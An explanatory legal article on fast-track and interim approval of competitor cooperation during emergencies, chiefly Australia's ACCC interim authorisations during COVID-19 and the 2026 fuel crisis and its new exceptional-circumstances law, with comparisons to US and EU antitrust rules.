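# Expedited and interim approval of competitor agreements during emergencies

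## Why competitors need permission to cooperate, and why it is slow

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) forbids rival companies to agree on matters they should decide separately, such as what to charge, how much to make and whom to supply. Most legal systems allow exceptions, because some agreements between rivals do no harm and others do more good than harm, but getting an exception normally takes months. Where no authority grants exceptions, companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal, and bear the consequences if they are wrong.

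This timetable is too slow for emergencies. During wars, natural disasters and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments have used faster procedures, some of which gave an answer within days or even hours. Artificial intelligence could raise the same problem. A developer that found a dangerous ability in its newest model might want its competitors to stop work along with it, but an agreement among competitors to stop may break the law.

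Suppose two wholesalers supply most of a region's hospitals with saline, and a flood closes the factory that serves them both. The next day, they want to pool their remaining stock and agree on which hospitals get it first. Their motive is decent, but the plan requires two competitors to tell each other how much stock they hold and to divide up customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies in the United States, lists capacity and the allocation of customers among the subjects that may bring antitrust scrutiny when competitors discuss them.

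### What the laws forbid

In the United States, the basic rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" (OpenJurist, *15 USC 1*). A violation is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a company, or a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both for an individual. According to the FTC, the fine can instead be twice the gain or loss from the offence. Read literally, the section would ban much ordinary business. An FTC guide to the antitrust laws notes that even a two-person partnership restrains trade in some sense, and that the Supreme Court long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints.

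The European rule is Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. It covers agreements between "undertakings" (businesses of any kind), decisions of trade associations, and "concerted practices" (coordination that falls short of an agreement). It prohibits them if they may affect trade between member states and have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. The word "object" means that an agreement can break the rule because of its aim alone, without proof that it did harm. The Article's examples include agreements that limit or control production, technical development or investment, so the rule applies to research as well as sales. A prohibited agreement is automatically void, so neither side can enforce it.

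Article 101 also has its own exception for agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. It must give consumers a fair share of the benefit. Its restrictions must be indispensable to that benefit, and they must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

Part IV of Australia's Competition and Consumer Act 2010 bans some conduct regardless of its effect, chiefly cartels, which are agreements between competitors to fix prices, restrict output, share out customers or rig bids. Other agreements break the Act only if they substantially lessen competition. Australian Competition Law's reference guide, *Authorisation and notification*, lists exclusive dealing and misuse of market power as subject to the same test.

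### Condemned outright, or weighed case by case

American courts draw a similar line. Some agreements are illegal *per se* ("in itself"). According to a Department of Justice speech on agreements between competitors, the Supreme Court describes these as a small group of practices that courts conclusively presume to be unreasonable because of their harm to competition and "lack of any redeeming virtue". Courts judge all other agreements under the rule of reason, which Justice Brandeis described in a 1918 case about the Chicago Board of Trade. The court looks at the facts peculiar to the business and at its condition before and after the restraint. A claimant can start by showing that the companies have market power and that the restraint is anticompetitive in nature. The companies must then offer a justification related to competition, and the court weighs the two sides.

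In a per se case, courts do not weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms. Once the government or a private claimant proves a plain price-fixing agreement, the FTC says, "there is no defense to it." The companies may not argue that their prices were reasonable or that they had to avoid cut-throat competition. The Supreme Court ruled in *Socony-Vacuum*, a 1940 oil case in Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline*, that companies cannot excuse price fixing by pointing to the problems they meant to solve.

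The FTC calls agreements to restrict output "just as illegal" as price fixing, because a smaller supply drives the price up. In such an agreement, competitors commit to make, develop or sell less than each would alone, or to do so later. One seller acting alone has little reason to cut back, since its rivals would take the lost sales. An agreement removes that risk. The FTC's example is a group of oil importers who agreed to stop importing or selling lubricants in Puerto Rico. They wanted the legislature to repeal an environmental deposit fee, and they warned of shortages and higher prices. The FTC challenged the agreement as inherently likely to harm competition, even though the importers' direct aim was to change the law, not to raise prices.

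The saline wholesalers' legal position is unclear. They would argue that pooling does the opposite of restricting supply, because it gets more saline to the patients who need it. But they would also be dividing customers, a form of market allocation, which Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists among the agreements that courts condemn per se. Felstead also warns that courts could treat a coordinated pause, in which AI developers agree to stop developing or releasing certain models until stated conditions are met, as an output restriction.

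The three systems differ most in how they treat cartels. American courts do not excuse a cartel because it serves a good cause. In the EU, the exception in Article 101 covers, by its wording, "any agreement" that meets four conditions, but a plain cartel would struggle to meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition authority, calls cartels the most flagrant breach of the Article. Australia's regulator can approve even a cartel if the public benefit is large enough. Companies that need to hold back supply for the public good are therefore in a much better legal position in Australia than in the United States.

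### Who can sue

The Department of Justice can prosecute companies and individuals for breaking the Sherman Act, and it can also bring civil cases. The FTC can bring only civil cases. If no one else could sue, the wholesalers could telephone both agencies on Monday night and ask them to promise not to bring a case.

Section 4 of the Clayton Act (Justia, *Suits by persons injured*, 2024) lets any person injured in business or property by an antitrust violation sue for three times the damage, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. If an agreement among wholesalers cost a group of hospitals $2 million, the hospitals could recover $6 million and their legal costs. Injured customers can also sue in Europe and Australia, but there they recover only their actual loss.

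Competitors also face legal risk from American states. APECCP's *Clayton Act* lists a separate section on actions by state attorneys general, who can sue on behalf of their residents. States also have their own antitrust statutes, and federal agencies cannot promise that California, for example, will not enforce its own. JD Supra's *Inside Competition* (2026) reports that California's senior antitrust official has signalled that the state will revive criminal enforcement under its Cartwright Act after more than 25 years without a prosecution, and that a new law has raised the penalties.

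### Authorisation and self-assessment

In Australia, companies can ask the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) for authorisation, a statutory decision that lets named parties do something competition law would otherwise forbid. If the Act bans the conduct outright, the applicants must show that the likely public benefit outweighs the likely public harm. For other conduct, they need only show that it will not substantially lessen competition. The ACCC can also make a class exemption, which permits a particular kind of conduct for up to ten years. Anyone who meets the conditions can rely on it without applying individually. The only active class exemption that the ACCC describes covers collective bargaining by small businesses, which would not help the wholesalers.

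The European Union and the United States rely mainly on self-assessment. Until 2004, companies could notify the European Commission of an agreement and ask for an exemption. Since then, they have had to decide for themselves whether an agreement meets Article 101's four conditions for exemption, although in 2020 the Commission resumed issuing comfort letters, which give companies written assurance. American companies have always had to judge for themselves whether most agreements are legal, using legal advice, past cases and agency guidance.

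In principle, self-assessment is the fastest system, because the wholesalers can start on Tuesday morning without asking anybody. But they can't be certain that their agreement is legal, and Felstead argues that uncertainty alone can deter companies from agreements that would survive a court case. American companies currently have less guidance than usual, because the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. The agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations* (2026), and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

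### Protection and forbearance

An American company that wants more than its own lawyers' opinion can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the proposed conduct. The letter gives much weaker protection than an Australian authorisation.

While an authorisation is in force, the conduct it covers does not breach the Australian Act, so rivals and customers cannot sue under the Act over that conduct. This is statutory protection, which is written into law and binds courts and private claimants as well as the regulator. A business review letter gives only enforcement forbearance, meaning that the regulator says it will not act but others still can. Under the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010), the letter states the Department's intention as of its date, and the Department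 remains "completely free" to sue later. The letter does not cover a company that did not join in the request, and the Department gives no oral clearance. However, the procedure records that the Department has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had said it would not challenge, provided that the companies made full and true disclosure when they asked.

A business review letter gives companies only limited assurance, as a recent withdrawal shows. In 1987 the Department of Justice told Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares, that it had no current intention to bring an antitrust action to stop the new business. It withdrew the letter 39 years later, in August 2026, because ISS had moved into corporate consulting, which the letter never covered, according to the Department's *Justice Department Withdraws Business Review Letter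 Issued to Proxy Advisory Firm*. The Department did not reverse its view of the conduct it had originally reviewed. But Florida's attorney general had filed an antitrust lawsuit in November 2025, while the letter was still in effect, according to *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry*, by Waldman, Lesnick and colleagues.

### Where the months go

The ACCC must decide a new application within six months, or up to twelve if it has already issued a draft decision and the applicant agrees. The companies usually talk to the ACCC before applying, then file a form with supporting evidence, a public version of anything confidential, and a $7,500 fee. The ACCC spends much of the review period hearing from people other than the applicants. It publishes the application and normally consults customers, competitors and others with an interest, then issues a draft decision and invites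 comments. Anyone interested can ask for a conference with a commissioner before the final decision. Even a favourable decision usually takes effect only after 21 days, to leave time for a challenge in the Australian Competition Tribunal. Australia's interim authorisation is meant to cover this wait.

Much of the delay in getting an American business review letter comes from collecting facts. The Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* explains that first requests about joint ventures and information exchanges often contain too little information to judge, so officials have to ask for more. If the companies supply a specified set of material at the start, the Department aims to finish its review in 60 to 90 days, though it calls this a target rather than a deadline. For a joint venture, the material includes the market position of every firm in the relevant market, the ten largest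 customers with their estimated annual purchases, and the participants' business plans from the previous two years.

In practice, letters have taken longer. Lent and Keskey (2020), in *Competitor Collaborations During COVID-19*, give an average of 127 days between request and answer from 2010 to 2019. Lathrop GPM, a law firm, found that response times since 2015 ranged from nearly three months to close to a year. On July 8, 2026, the Department announced the return of the programme, which had been inactive since 2021. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026) warns that staff shortages may delay answers beyond the old norm of three to six months.

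Approval takes time because regulators need to check what applicants tell them. Applicants know far more about their market than officials do, and they have an incentive to describe their plan favorably. Regulators use consultation and document requests to find out what the applicants left out. An emergency procedure has to drop these steps, postpone them until after the decision, or complete them before the emergency begins, and each option carries its own risk of approving a harmful agreement.

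### Five questions for any fast procedure

The saline wholesalers, or anyone else in a hurry, would need to know five things about a procedure before relying on it.

1. What triggers it? Companies can start some procedures themselves by applying. Others stay closed until a minister declares an emergency or a government department invites the companies in.
2. What test applies? An authority may ask whether the agreement harms competition, or it may ask whether the public benefit outweighs the harm. An agreement to hold back supply will rarely pass the first test and might pass the second.
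3. How fast is it? The honest measure runs from the first telephone call to the moment when the companies can safely act. Official time limits can start much later, once the authority has a complete file.
4. Whom does its protection bind? A promise from one agency leaves other agencies, the states, foreign authorities and private claimants free to sue. Statutory protection binds more of them, though only within the country that passed the statute.
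5. How does it end? Permission may lapse on a fixed date, stop when the emergency does, or disappear because the authority changes its mind. The companies also need to know whether they remain safe for what they did while it lasted, and what they must do with the information they exchanged. After the flood, each wholesaler will still know the other's stock levels and customers.

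## Australia's interim authorisation

If the two saline wholesalers were in Australia, they could ask the ACCC for permission to start before it had finished examining their plan. Section 91 of the Competition and Consumer Act lets the ACCC grant interim authorisation while it decides the full application. The National Pharmaceutical Services Association, whose members distribute medicines, was an early applicant in a similar position during the COVID-19 pandemic. It wanted its members to cooperate so that patients would still have fair access to medicines if supplies ran short. It received interim authorisation one business day after applying, according to the ACCC's *COVID-19-related authorisations* (2021).

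### From the first call to the final decision

During the pandemic, ACCC staff used informal talks before an application to warn companies which parts of a plan were likely to cause concern. Some companies revised their plans and others dropped them, in some cases before filing anything.

The next step is a formal application. If it is not valid under the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010* (2024), the ACCC has five business days to tell the applicant why. The ACCC must announce the application and keep the documents on a public register, but applicants can ask it to exclude confidential material. It must agree if the material describes a secret formula or process, or current production costs, and it may agree in other cases.

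The ACCC cannot authorise anything that companies did before its decision. If competitors settle the details of an agreement among themselves before applying, they may break the law, and no later authorisation can cure the breach. *Competitor Collaboration in the Shadow of COVID-19* (Guirguis, Howarth and colleagues, 2020) advises companies to see a lawyer before any serious discussions begin. Companies can also limit the risk by having a single company or a trade association apply for everyone. The Act allows this because an authorisation can protect other companies named in the application, as well as companies that join later if the ACCC specifies them or their type.

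An applicant that needs a quick decision requests interim authorisation when it applies for authorisation, and explains why the matter is urgent. The ACCC's commissioners, who normally meet once a week, then decide the request. The ACCC's standard target for urgent requests is 28 days. Interim authorisation can take effect immediately, without the 21-day wait that usually follows a final decision.

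The remaining steps take place after the companies have started cooperating, as a 2020 fuel case shows. The Australian Institute of Petroleum, which represents the country's four largest oil companies, applied on 2 April for permission to cooperate on fuel supply and on the use of refineries and storage. The ACCC granted interim authorisation the next day. It opened a public consultation on 14 April and took submissions until 1 May. On 20 May it replaced the interim authorisation with a new one. It published a draft decision on 23 July, consulted again, and made its final decision on 10 September. The final authorisation took effect on 2 October, six months after the application. The companies had been allowed to cooperate since 3 April.

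If the ACCC misses the statutory deadline for its final decision, the law treats it as having granted the application, according to Australian Competition Law's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Cth) Section 90*.

### Two different tests

The ACCC can give a cartel final authorisation only if it finds that the public benefit outweighs the harm. Parliament added an emergency version of this test in 2020. If the government has declared a national emergency, the ACCC can authorise conduct that is likely to help the response or recovery, but it must still find that the benefits outweigh the harm.

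To grant interim authorisation, the ACCC need only consider it "appropriate". It looks at how urgent the conduct is, what harm the applicant and others might suffer, and whether the conduct would change the market in ways that the ACCC could not reverse if it later refused final authorisation.

The wholesalers' plan would do well on all of them. Hospitals could run out of saline within days. If the ACCC later decided against the plan, the wholesalers could stop pooling stock and go back to competing for customers, although each would still know what it had learned about the other. Permanently closing one of their two warehouses and serving the whole region from the other might save money and even pass the final test. But it would be a poor candidate for interim authorisation, because the ACCC could not reverse the closure.

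An interim authorisation does not guarantee a final one. The ACCC warned the banks of this in March 2020, when it granted one of the first interim authorisations of the pandemic.

### The pandemic record

The ACCC received 33 applications connected with the pandemic, most of them in the six weeks from mid-March 2020. That is about as many as it receives in a typical year. It granted final authorisation to 28, and the applicants withdrew the other five. Every application included a request for urgent interim authorisation. The ACCC published the time it took over the first 29 interim decisions:

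| Business days from application to interim decision | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Same day | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 |

The median time for the 29 decisions was two business days, against a standard target of 20. Twelve took a day or less. The two same-day decisions were on a second application by the banks and an application by a group of insurers led by Suncorp. The slowest decision took 11 business days and concerned 7-Eleven's plan to close some of its shops.

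A separate count by the law firm Mallesons is similar. Its *ACCC authorisations keep industries afloat during COVID-19* (2020) lists 30 interim authorisations by mid-July, 27 of them granted in less than a week.

These figures slightly understate the wait. They leave out weekends, so a request filed on a Friday and granted on a Monday counts as one day. They also exclude the informal talks before the application, and the ACCC did not publish how long those took.

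To work this quickly, the ACCC moved staff from non-urgent projects to the applications, and project teams worked weekends and late nights. Specialists in telecommunications, energy and fuel helped with cases in their industries. The commissioners met several times a week. The ACCC also consulted far less than usual before granting interim authorisation. It approved broader cooperation than it normally would because companies could not predict exactly what they would need to do together. A regulator could work this way for a few months in a national crisis, but not all the time.

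The 28 approvals and five withdrawals do not show how often the ACCC turned companies down, because it did most of its refusing earlier, in the informal talks. It later described some of the enquiries that went no further as opportunistic and others as "nice to have", from companies that had heard how flexible it was being but had no real need. It did not say how many of these enquiries there were, so nobody outside the ACCC can work out its true approval rate. Mallesons found that several applicants withdrew because government action had made their plans unnecessary. Shopping centre owners, for instance, gave up their interim authorisation to agree on rent relief for small tenants after the government introduced a mandatory code on the subject.

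### The banks

On 19 March 2020, the Australian Banking Association asked the ACCC to authorise an agreement among its member banks on a relief package for small businesses. Eleven banks had already committed to the package, subject to the ACCC's approval. The ACCC's published decision, *Australian Banking Association* (2020), sets out the terms. A business with total debts of less than $3 million could defer all loan repayments for six months if it was up to date with them and told its bank that COVID-19 had affected it. The bank would add the unpaid interest to the loan. Banks normally compete on loan terms, so agreeing to offer the same terms carried an obvious legal risk.

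The ACCC granted interim authorisation the next day, without consulting the public. It reasoned that the package was temporary, applied only to existing loans, and left each bank free to offer its customers something better. A common package would also be easier to explain to business owners than a different scheme at every bank. The ACCC thought the agreement was unlikely to have a lasting effect on competition.

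The association soon applied again and later withdrew one of its applications. Its final authorisation, which covered relief for individuals as well as businesses, took effect in September 2020 and was due to run until August 2021.

### The supermarkets

On Friday 20 March 2020, as shoppers were emptying the shelves, Coles applied to the ACCC on behalf of itself and its competitors Woolworths, ALDI and Metcash for authorisation to cooperate in keeping groceries in supply and distributing them fairly. The ACCC granted interim authorisation on Monday 23 March. On Thursday 26 March it revoked that authorisation and issued another with conditions. The supermarkets could therefore start cooperating three days before the ACCC had settled the conditions.

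The authorisation mainly covered meetings of a Supermarket Taskforce that the Department of Home Affairs had set up. The ACCC attended the meetings, so it could hear the supermarkets' proposals as they made them. On 9 June, it replaced the authorisation again to narrow what the supermarkets could do. Its final authorisation, granted on 3 September, ran until 31 March 2021. The ACCC then granted interim authorisation for an extension so that the supermarkets would be ready for further lockdowns.

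### The fuel companies in 2026

The ACCC used the same power in March 2026, when war in the Middle East disrupted fuel supplies to Australia. By 18 March, the average price of diesel in the five largest cities had risen by 35 cents a litre in a week, and some places were running short. Late that day, the ACCC received an application from the AIP and its members, Ampol, BP, Mobil and Viva Energy. It granted interim authorisation on 20 March, allowing the companies to exchange information and coordinate deliveries to relieve shortages anywhere in the country. The authorisation did not allow them to discuss prices, which they had not asked to do.

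The ACCC worried most about independent distributors, local businesses that buy fuel from the large companies and supply customers in their areas. These distributors were already vulnerable. The AIP had said on 11 March that its members were giving priority to regular customers and had stopped spot sales (one-off sales at the day's price). If the four companies planned deliveries together, they might agree to serve their own customers first. The ACCC therefore required each company to follow any government direction or advice about supplying independent distributors and wholesalers, and added further conditions to keep independent distribution going.

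The ACCC was investigating the industry at the same time. On 19 March, between the application and the decision, the Australian Institute of Petroleum (AIP) protested about a new inquiry into alleged misconduct by fuel suppliers, calling it "an unwelcome distraction from the urgent tasks at hand" in its *AIP Statement on ACCC Investigation into Regional Diesel Supply* (2026). The authorisation covered only what the companies did from 20 March onwards, so it could not protect them from findings about earlier conduct. The public had until 14 April to comment on the AIP's request for a full 12-month authorisation, according to the ACCC's *Weekly fuel price monitoring report* (2026).

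### What the ACCC refused

Throughout the pandemic, the ACCC said it would not authorise companies to agree on prices. Its chair, Rod Sims, argued that price competition mattered as much as ever when many people were short of money. Price agreements were also unnecessary, since companies could share medicines or keep supermarkets stocked without them.

In practice, the ban had exceptions. The ACCC let landlords agree on rent relief and let doctors in New South Wales bargain together with private hospitals over their pay. It let the airline Rex coordinate flights and share revenue with QantasLink and Virgin Australia on ten regional routes, on condition that they charged no more than their February 2020 fares. Guirguis and colleagues' survey of the decisions supports the narrower conclusion that the ACCC kept prices out of almost every authorisation and, where it let companies coordinate on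 them, did not allow them to use the permission to disadvantage consumers.

Private Healthcare Australia, the private health insurers' association, had permission for its members to agree on wider coverage and financial relief. It applied to extend this permission and to broaden it, partly so that insurers could coordinate the release of money they had set aside for claims delayed by the pandemic. In 2021 the ACCC granted interim authorisation for the extension but refused most of the additions, because the insurers had not shown that working together on them was better than each insurer deciding for itself. The association withdrew its whole application on 8 April 2021.

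The dates may help explain the difference. In March 2020, nobody knew how bad the pandemic would be, and the ACCC gave applicants the benefit of the doubt. A year later, it had better information and was less willing to do so. Applying early in a crisis seems to help, although one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Conditions and revocation

The ACCC can revoke an interim authorisation at any time, and it used this power to narrow or tighten permissions as it learned more. It could also broaden them, as it did in June 2020 when it replaced the interim authorisation for Victoria's hospitals to let them form regional groups to deal with outbreaks.

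Mallesons found that more than 80% of the interim authorisations had conditions requiring the parties to notify or report to the ACCC. The shopping centre owners had to give 24 hours' notice before introducing any rent relief measure. Medicine distributors would have to report every two weeks under the proposed terms of their final authorisation. Chicken producers, who received interim authorisation in August 2020 one day after applying, had to report each material decision weekly.

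Under section 88 of the Act, an authorisation stops protecting companies that fail to comply with one of its conditions. Anyone who suffers a loss from conduct that breaks the Act can then sue, and has six years to do so. A company that forgot to send a required report could therefore have to defend an ordinary cartel case without the authorisation's protection.

Revocation also makes the permission less secure, because companies that have reorganised their deliveries around an agreement may have to separate them again at short notice. Some authorisations dealt with this in advance. The ACCC proposed that any agreement among the health insurers should end as soon as the authorisation did, and proposed a similar rule for energy companies.

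### Permission to supply less

Most of the pandemic authorisations helped companies supply more or share out what they had, but a few let them supply less. Those few are the most useful precedents for an agreement to hold a product back, since a restriction on supply is likely to be illegal in Australia regardless of its effect, as Guirguis and colleagues note.

7-Eleven wanted to arrange with some of its franchisees, who run their shops as separate businesses, to close temporarily or open for fewer hours. The ACCC granted interim authorisation after 11 business days, and the final authorisation took effect on 20 August 2020. 7-Eleven had to tell the ACCC which franchisees it planned to approach and, before any shop closed or cut its hours, which had agreed. In 2021, the ACCC granted interim authorisation for an extension. Rex's agreement with its competitors also allowed them to plan a reduced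 timetable together, and the ACCC required monthly updates for the public register.

The decisions show that Australian law does not absolutely bar approval of a cut in supply. But few people were already travelling or buying petrol and snacks when the companies applied, and without an agreement they would have been running near-empty planes and shops. An agreement to withhold something customers still want would deprive the public of more, so the applicants would need to show a larger benefit. None of the pandemic cases tested how the ACCC would weigh such a benefit.

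### Relying on the applicants' word

When the ACCC grants interim authorisation before consulting, it has to rely much more on what the applicants tell it. In the bank decision, the Banking Association supplied the figure that the package would cover 98% of small businesses. It also assured the ACCC that several banks were willing to offer more generous terms, which supported the ACCC's view that competition would survive. Mallesons could not find any public benefit argument that the ACCC had rejected outright across the interim authorisations up to July 2020.

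The ACCC is more demanding in less urgent cases. Its *Application for minor variation form* (2026), which companies use to request small changes to an existing authorisation, warns that statements without supporting evidence will probably carry less weight. The form also requires a public version with enough detail for others to comment. A new agreement among the country's largest banks needed less evidence than these small changes do because it could not wait.

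The ACCC also had sources other than the applicants. Mallesons found that 21 of the 32 applications it counted responded to calls from governments or regulators for an industry to act together, so in most cases someone other than the applicants had already seen a need. State health departments made the hospital applications themselves. In 2026, the ACCC was already monitoring fuel prices, had met fuel company executives earlier in the week, and was receiving complaints from the public (more than 3,000 by 24 March). It could write conditions for independent distributors within two days because it already knew a good deal about how the fuel market worked and who was likely to suffer. It would have had much less information to check the applicants' account against in an industry it had never studied.

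The ACCC's power to change or revoke an interim authorisation is also a safeguard, though a limited one. The ACCC can narrow a permission in June, as it did with the supermarkets, but it cannot undo what companies did in April or erase what they learned about each other. This is why irreversible harm matters so much in the interim test. If the ACCC wrongly concludes that a change can be reversed, revoking the authorisation later will do little to repair the harm.

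It is unclear how well interim authorisation worked. The ACCC's report on its own performance gives the number of applications and decisions and the days taken, but doesn't estimate how the agreements affected prices, choice or supply. The conditions, the narrower replacements and the decision to refuse the health insurers show that the ACCC kept scrutinising agreements after authorising them, though it may still have missed some problems.

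### How the ACCC compares itself with others

At the end of its report, the ACCC compared its system with those of other countries and concluded that its own had served Australia well. New Zealand had the most similar system, but it had no interim authorisation at the start of the pandemic and had to change its law to add it temporarily. Some governments suspended competition law by ministerial order. Elsewhere, companies relied on legal advice or on regulators' statements about which kinds of cooperation they would not challenge.

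Sims objected that such statements do not stop anyone else from suing, and that a company still has to decide whether its own plan falls within them. The ACCC added that regulators find these statements hard to write, because one broad enough to fit many industries may be too vague for any particular company to rely on. Some regulators had to set up informal consultations to explain what theirs meant. With interim authorisation, the ACCC could look at an actual plan, set conditions for it and see across the whole economy which competitors were working together.

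The comparison is fair on legal protection, where interim authorisation is plainly stronger than a regulator's promise, but it is less fair to Europe. The ACCC said that companies in the EU assess their own agreements, with no system for the regulator to confirm that they are legal. However, the European Commission had by then resumed issuing comfort letters, which offer less protection than an authorisation but give companies an answer about a specific plan.

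### Beyond the pandemic

The ACCC also grants interim authorisation in less dramatic cases. After the REDcycle recycling scheme for soft plastics stopped in November 2022, the ACCC let Coles and other companies work together on the problem. The ACCC's *Interim Authorisation Decision* (2022) attached conditions and allowed less than the applicants had asked for. According to Australian Competition Law, the ACCC has also granted urgent interim authorisation for manufacturers and others to cooperate on supplies of AdBlue, a fluid that many modern diesel engines need.

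The ACCC sometimes grants interim authorisation when there is no emergency. The Freight & Trade Alliance's *ACCC grants interim authorisation to Qantas and American Airlines* (2026) reports that on 1 April 2026 the ACCC allowed the two airlines to keep cooperating on flights across the Pacific while it considered their application for a new authorisation. This preserved an existing arrangement, so the ACCC did not have to let competitors start a new one before studying it.

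The ACCC updated its guidelines on authorisation in January 2026, but within months the government decided that better guidance would not be enough. According to Gadens' *Coordination in a crisis*, the government described the existing framework as "burdensome and slow" for urgent cases. Gilbert + Tobin's *ACCC gains fast track exemption and authorisation powers in exceptional circumstances* (2026) adds that even when the ACCC answers within 24 to 48 hours, its ordinary powers cannot protect companies that had to act before the answer came. If the saline wholesalers made their first shared delivery on Monday night and received interim authorisation on Tuesday afternoon, Monday's delivery would still be unprotected. Parliament addressed that gap in a new law in May 2026.

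## Australia's 2026 law on exceptional circumstances

The Competition and Consumer Amendment (Responding to Exceptional Circumstances) Act 2026 went through Parliament in twelve days. The government introduced the bill in the Senate on 13 May, about ten weeks after war broke out in the Middle East. The Senate passed it the next day and the House of Representatives passed it on 25 May, according to Australian Competition Law's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Responding to Exceptional Circumstances) Act 2026* (2026), which reproduces the main provisions and the debates. The Act took effect on 27 May.

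Under the Act, the government first declares a crisis. The ACCC can then permit cooperation more quickly than usual, either by authorising particular companies or by making a class exemption for anyone who meets its conditions. Companies can apply for an authorisation, but they have no right to a declaration. If the government does not make one, they have to rely on interim authorisation.

### Declaring a crisis

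Section 95AE lets the minister, in practice the Treasurer, declare exceptional circumstances. The Treasurer must be satisfied that such circumstances exist and are causing significant harm to the Australian economy or Australian consumers, or that they are likely to arise and would cause such harm. Giving the ACCC its faster powers must also be in the public interest.

The government wanted the power to act before harm began. Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister who took the bill through the House, gave the example of businesses working together to use less fuel before a shortage developed.

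The Act does not define "exceptional circumstances". The explanatory memorandum (the government's official guide to the bill) says the words have their ordinary meaning and that a definition might have limited when the Treasurer could act, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Responding to Exceptional Circumstances) Bill 2026* (2026). The section does not limit the power to matters involving fuel, so a Treasurer could at least consider using it for a very different threat, such as a dangerous capability in an AI model.

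A declaration can last for as long as the Treasurer thinks necessary to manage the emergency, up to six months. The Treasurer can extend it by up to three months at a time, and the Act does not limit the number of extensions. Section 95AF allows an extension only for circumstances that already exist and are causing harm, so a declaration made in anticipation of a crisis that never came would apparently have to end within six months. Either house of Parliament can cancel a declaration or an extension by disallowing it.

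A national emergency declaration gives the ACCC the same powers. The Governor-General makes this declaration under a 2020 law, on the Prime Minister's advice, for up to three months at a time. It covers harm on a national scale to life, health, property, the environment or essential services. The new declaration covers economic harm, so it can apply to a crisis that raises costs and disrupts trade without putting anyone in danger.

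The two saline wholesalers might not qualify under either law. The loss of one factory could be a disaster for a region's hospitals, but the government might not see it as significant harm to the economy or as a national emergency.

### What the ACCC can permit

Once a declaration is in force, a company can apply for authorisation under sections 92A to 92H. Section 92C requires an approved form and any documents that regulations prescribe. It does not mention a fee, and Mallesons' *Cooperation in a Crisis* (2026) describes the new route as cheaper and faster than the existing ones. The ACCC does not have to consult anyone or issue a draft decision, steps that take up much of an ordinary case. But the new sections set no deadline for the ACCC, so companies depend on its willingness to move quickly, as they did during the pandemic.

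Like an ordinary authorisation, an emergency one gives statutory protection and can cover companies other than the applicant. It can permit cartels but not mergers. The ACCC can attach conditions, such as requiring companies to get its approval before taking a particular step. Section 92B removes the protection if "any of the conditions" are not met. On a literal reading, if one company missed a required report, all the others could lose their protection too.

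The ACCC can revoke an authorisation if the conduct would not help with the crisis or is not appropriate, if the applicant supplied false or misleading information on an important point, or if someone has broken a condition. Revocation takes effect on the next business day. Otherwise the authorisation ends on the date the ACCC set or when the declaration ends, whichever comes first. Companies could therefore lose their protection because the Treasurer decided that the crisis was over, even if they still need their arrangement.

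The ACCC can instead make a class exemption under section 95AC, and companies then judge for themselves whether it covers their plan. The ACCC can limit the exemption to certain kinds of business or situation, and it can withdraw the benefit from a single company by written notice, with immediate effect. The ACCC ordinarily consults widely before making a class exemption, but it does not have to do so in a declared crisis.

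Dropping consultation saves time, but the ACCC may not hear from businesses that the agreement leaves out. McDonald, an opposition senator from Queensland, told the Senate about a flood that had cut every road into Cairns. By her account, the authorities arranged for food to be flown in and the ACCC gave an exemption, but the supplies went to Coles and Woolworths, and butchers, greengrocers and corner shops had no way to get stock. Independent fuel distributors had faced a similar risk in March, and the ACCC protected them because it already knew the industry well.

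### A lower test

Under the new test, the ACCC must be satisfied that the conduct would help, or would likely help, with the response to the crisis or the recovery from it. It must then "have regard to" the public benefit of that help and the harm the conduct would do. It may also consider other public benefits.

| Route | What the ACCC must find |
|---|---|
| Ordinary authorisation of a cartel | The public benefit outweighs the harm |
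| National emergency test, from 2020 until the 2026 Act | The conduct helps with the emergency, and the public benefit outweighs the harm |
| Interim authorisation | Interim authorisation is appropriate |
| Authorisation or class exemption under the 2026 Act | The conduct helps with the crisis, after considering benefit and harm |

Under the new test, the ACCC must consider the harm but does not have to decide whether the benefit outweighs it. The Act repealed the 2020 test for national emergencies, so the lower test now applies to those too.

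The ACCC is very unlikely to approve a plan that it thinks would do more harm than good, and it can still refuse one because it need only grant what it considers appropriate. The change matters more when the ACCC cannot tell whether the benefits would outweigh the harm. Suppose fuel companies want to divide up deliveries to farming districts during a shortage. Within two days, the ACCC might be confident that the plan would get diesel to farms, but not know how many independent distributors it would eventually put out of business. The ACCC could not give final approval under the ordinary test, but it can under the new one, and it can add conditions to protect the distributors.

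The new test is stricter in one respect, because an agreement unrelated to the declared crisis cannot pass, however much it would benefit the public. This should keep out opportunistic requests like those the ACCC received during the pandemic.

Interim authorisation already had a loose test, but a full review under the ordinary test follows. The 2026 Act provides for no such review. The ACCC can vary or revoke the authorisation but does not have to reassess it, so an agreement could run its full term without anyone having established that it did more good than harm.

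### Cover for past conduct

Section 92B of the Act also lets the ACCC authorise conduct that has already happened, which interim authorisation does not allow. If a declaration covered their flood, the saline wholesalers could receive protection on Tuesday for Monday night's delivery. They would still be taking a risk on Monday, because the ACCC could refuse.

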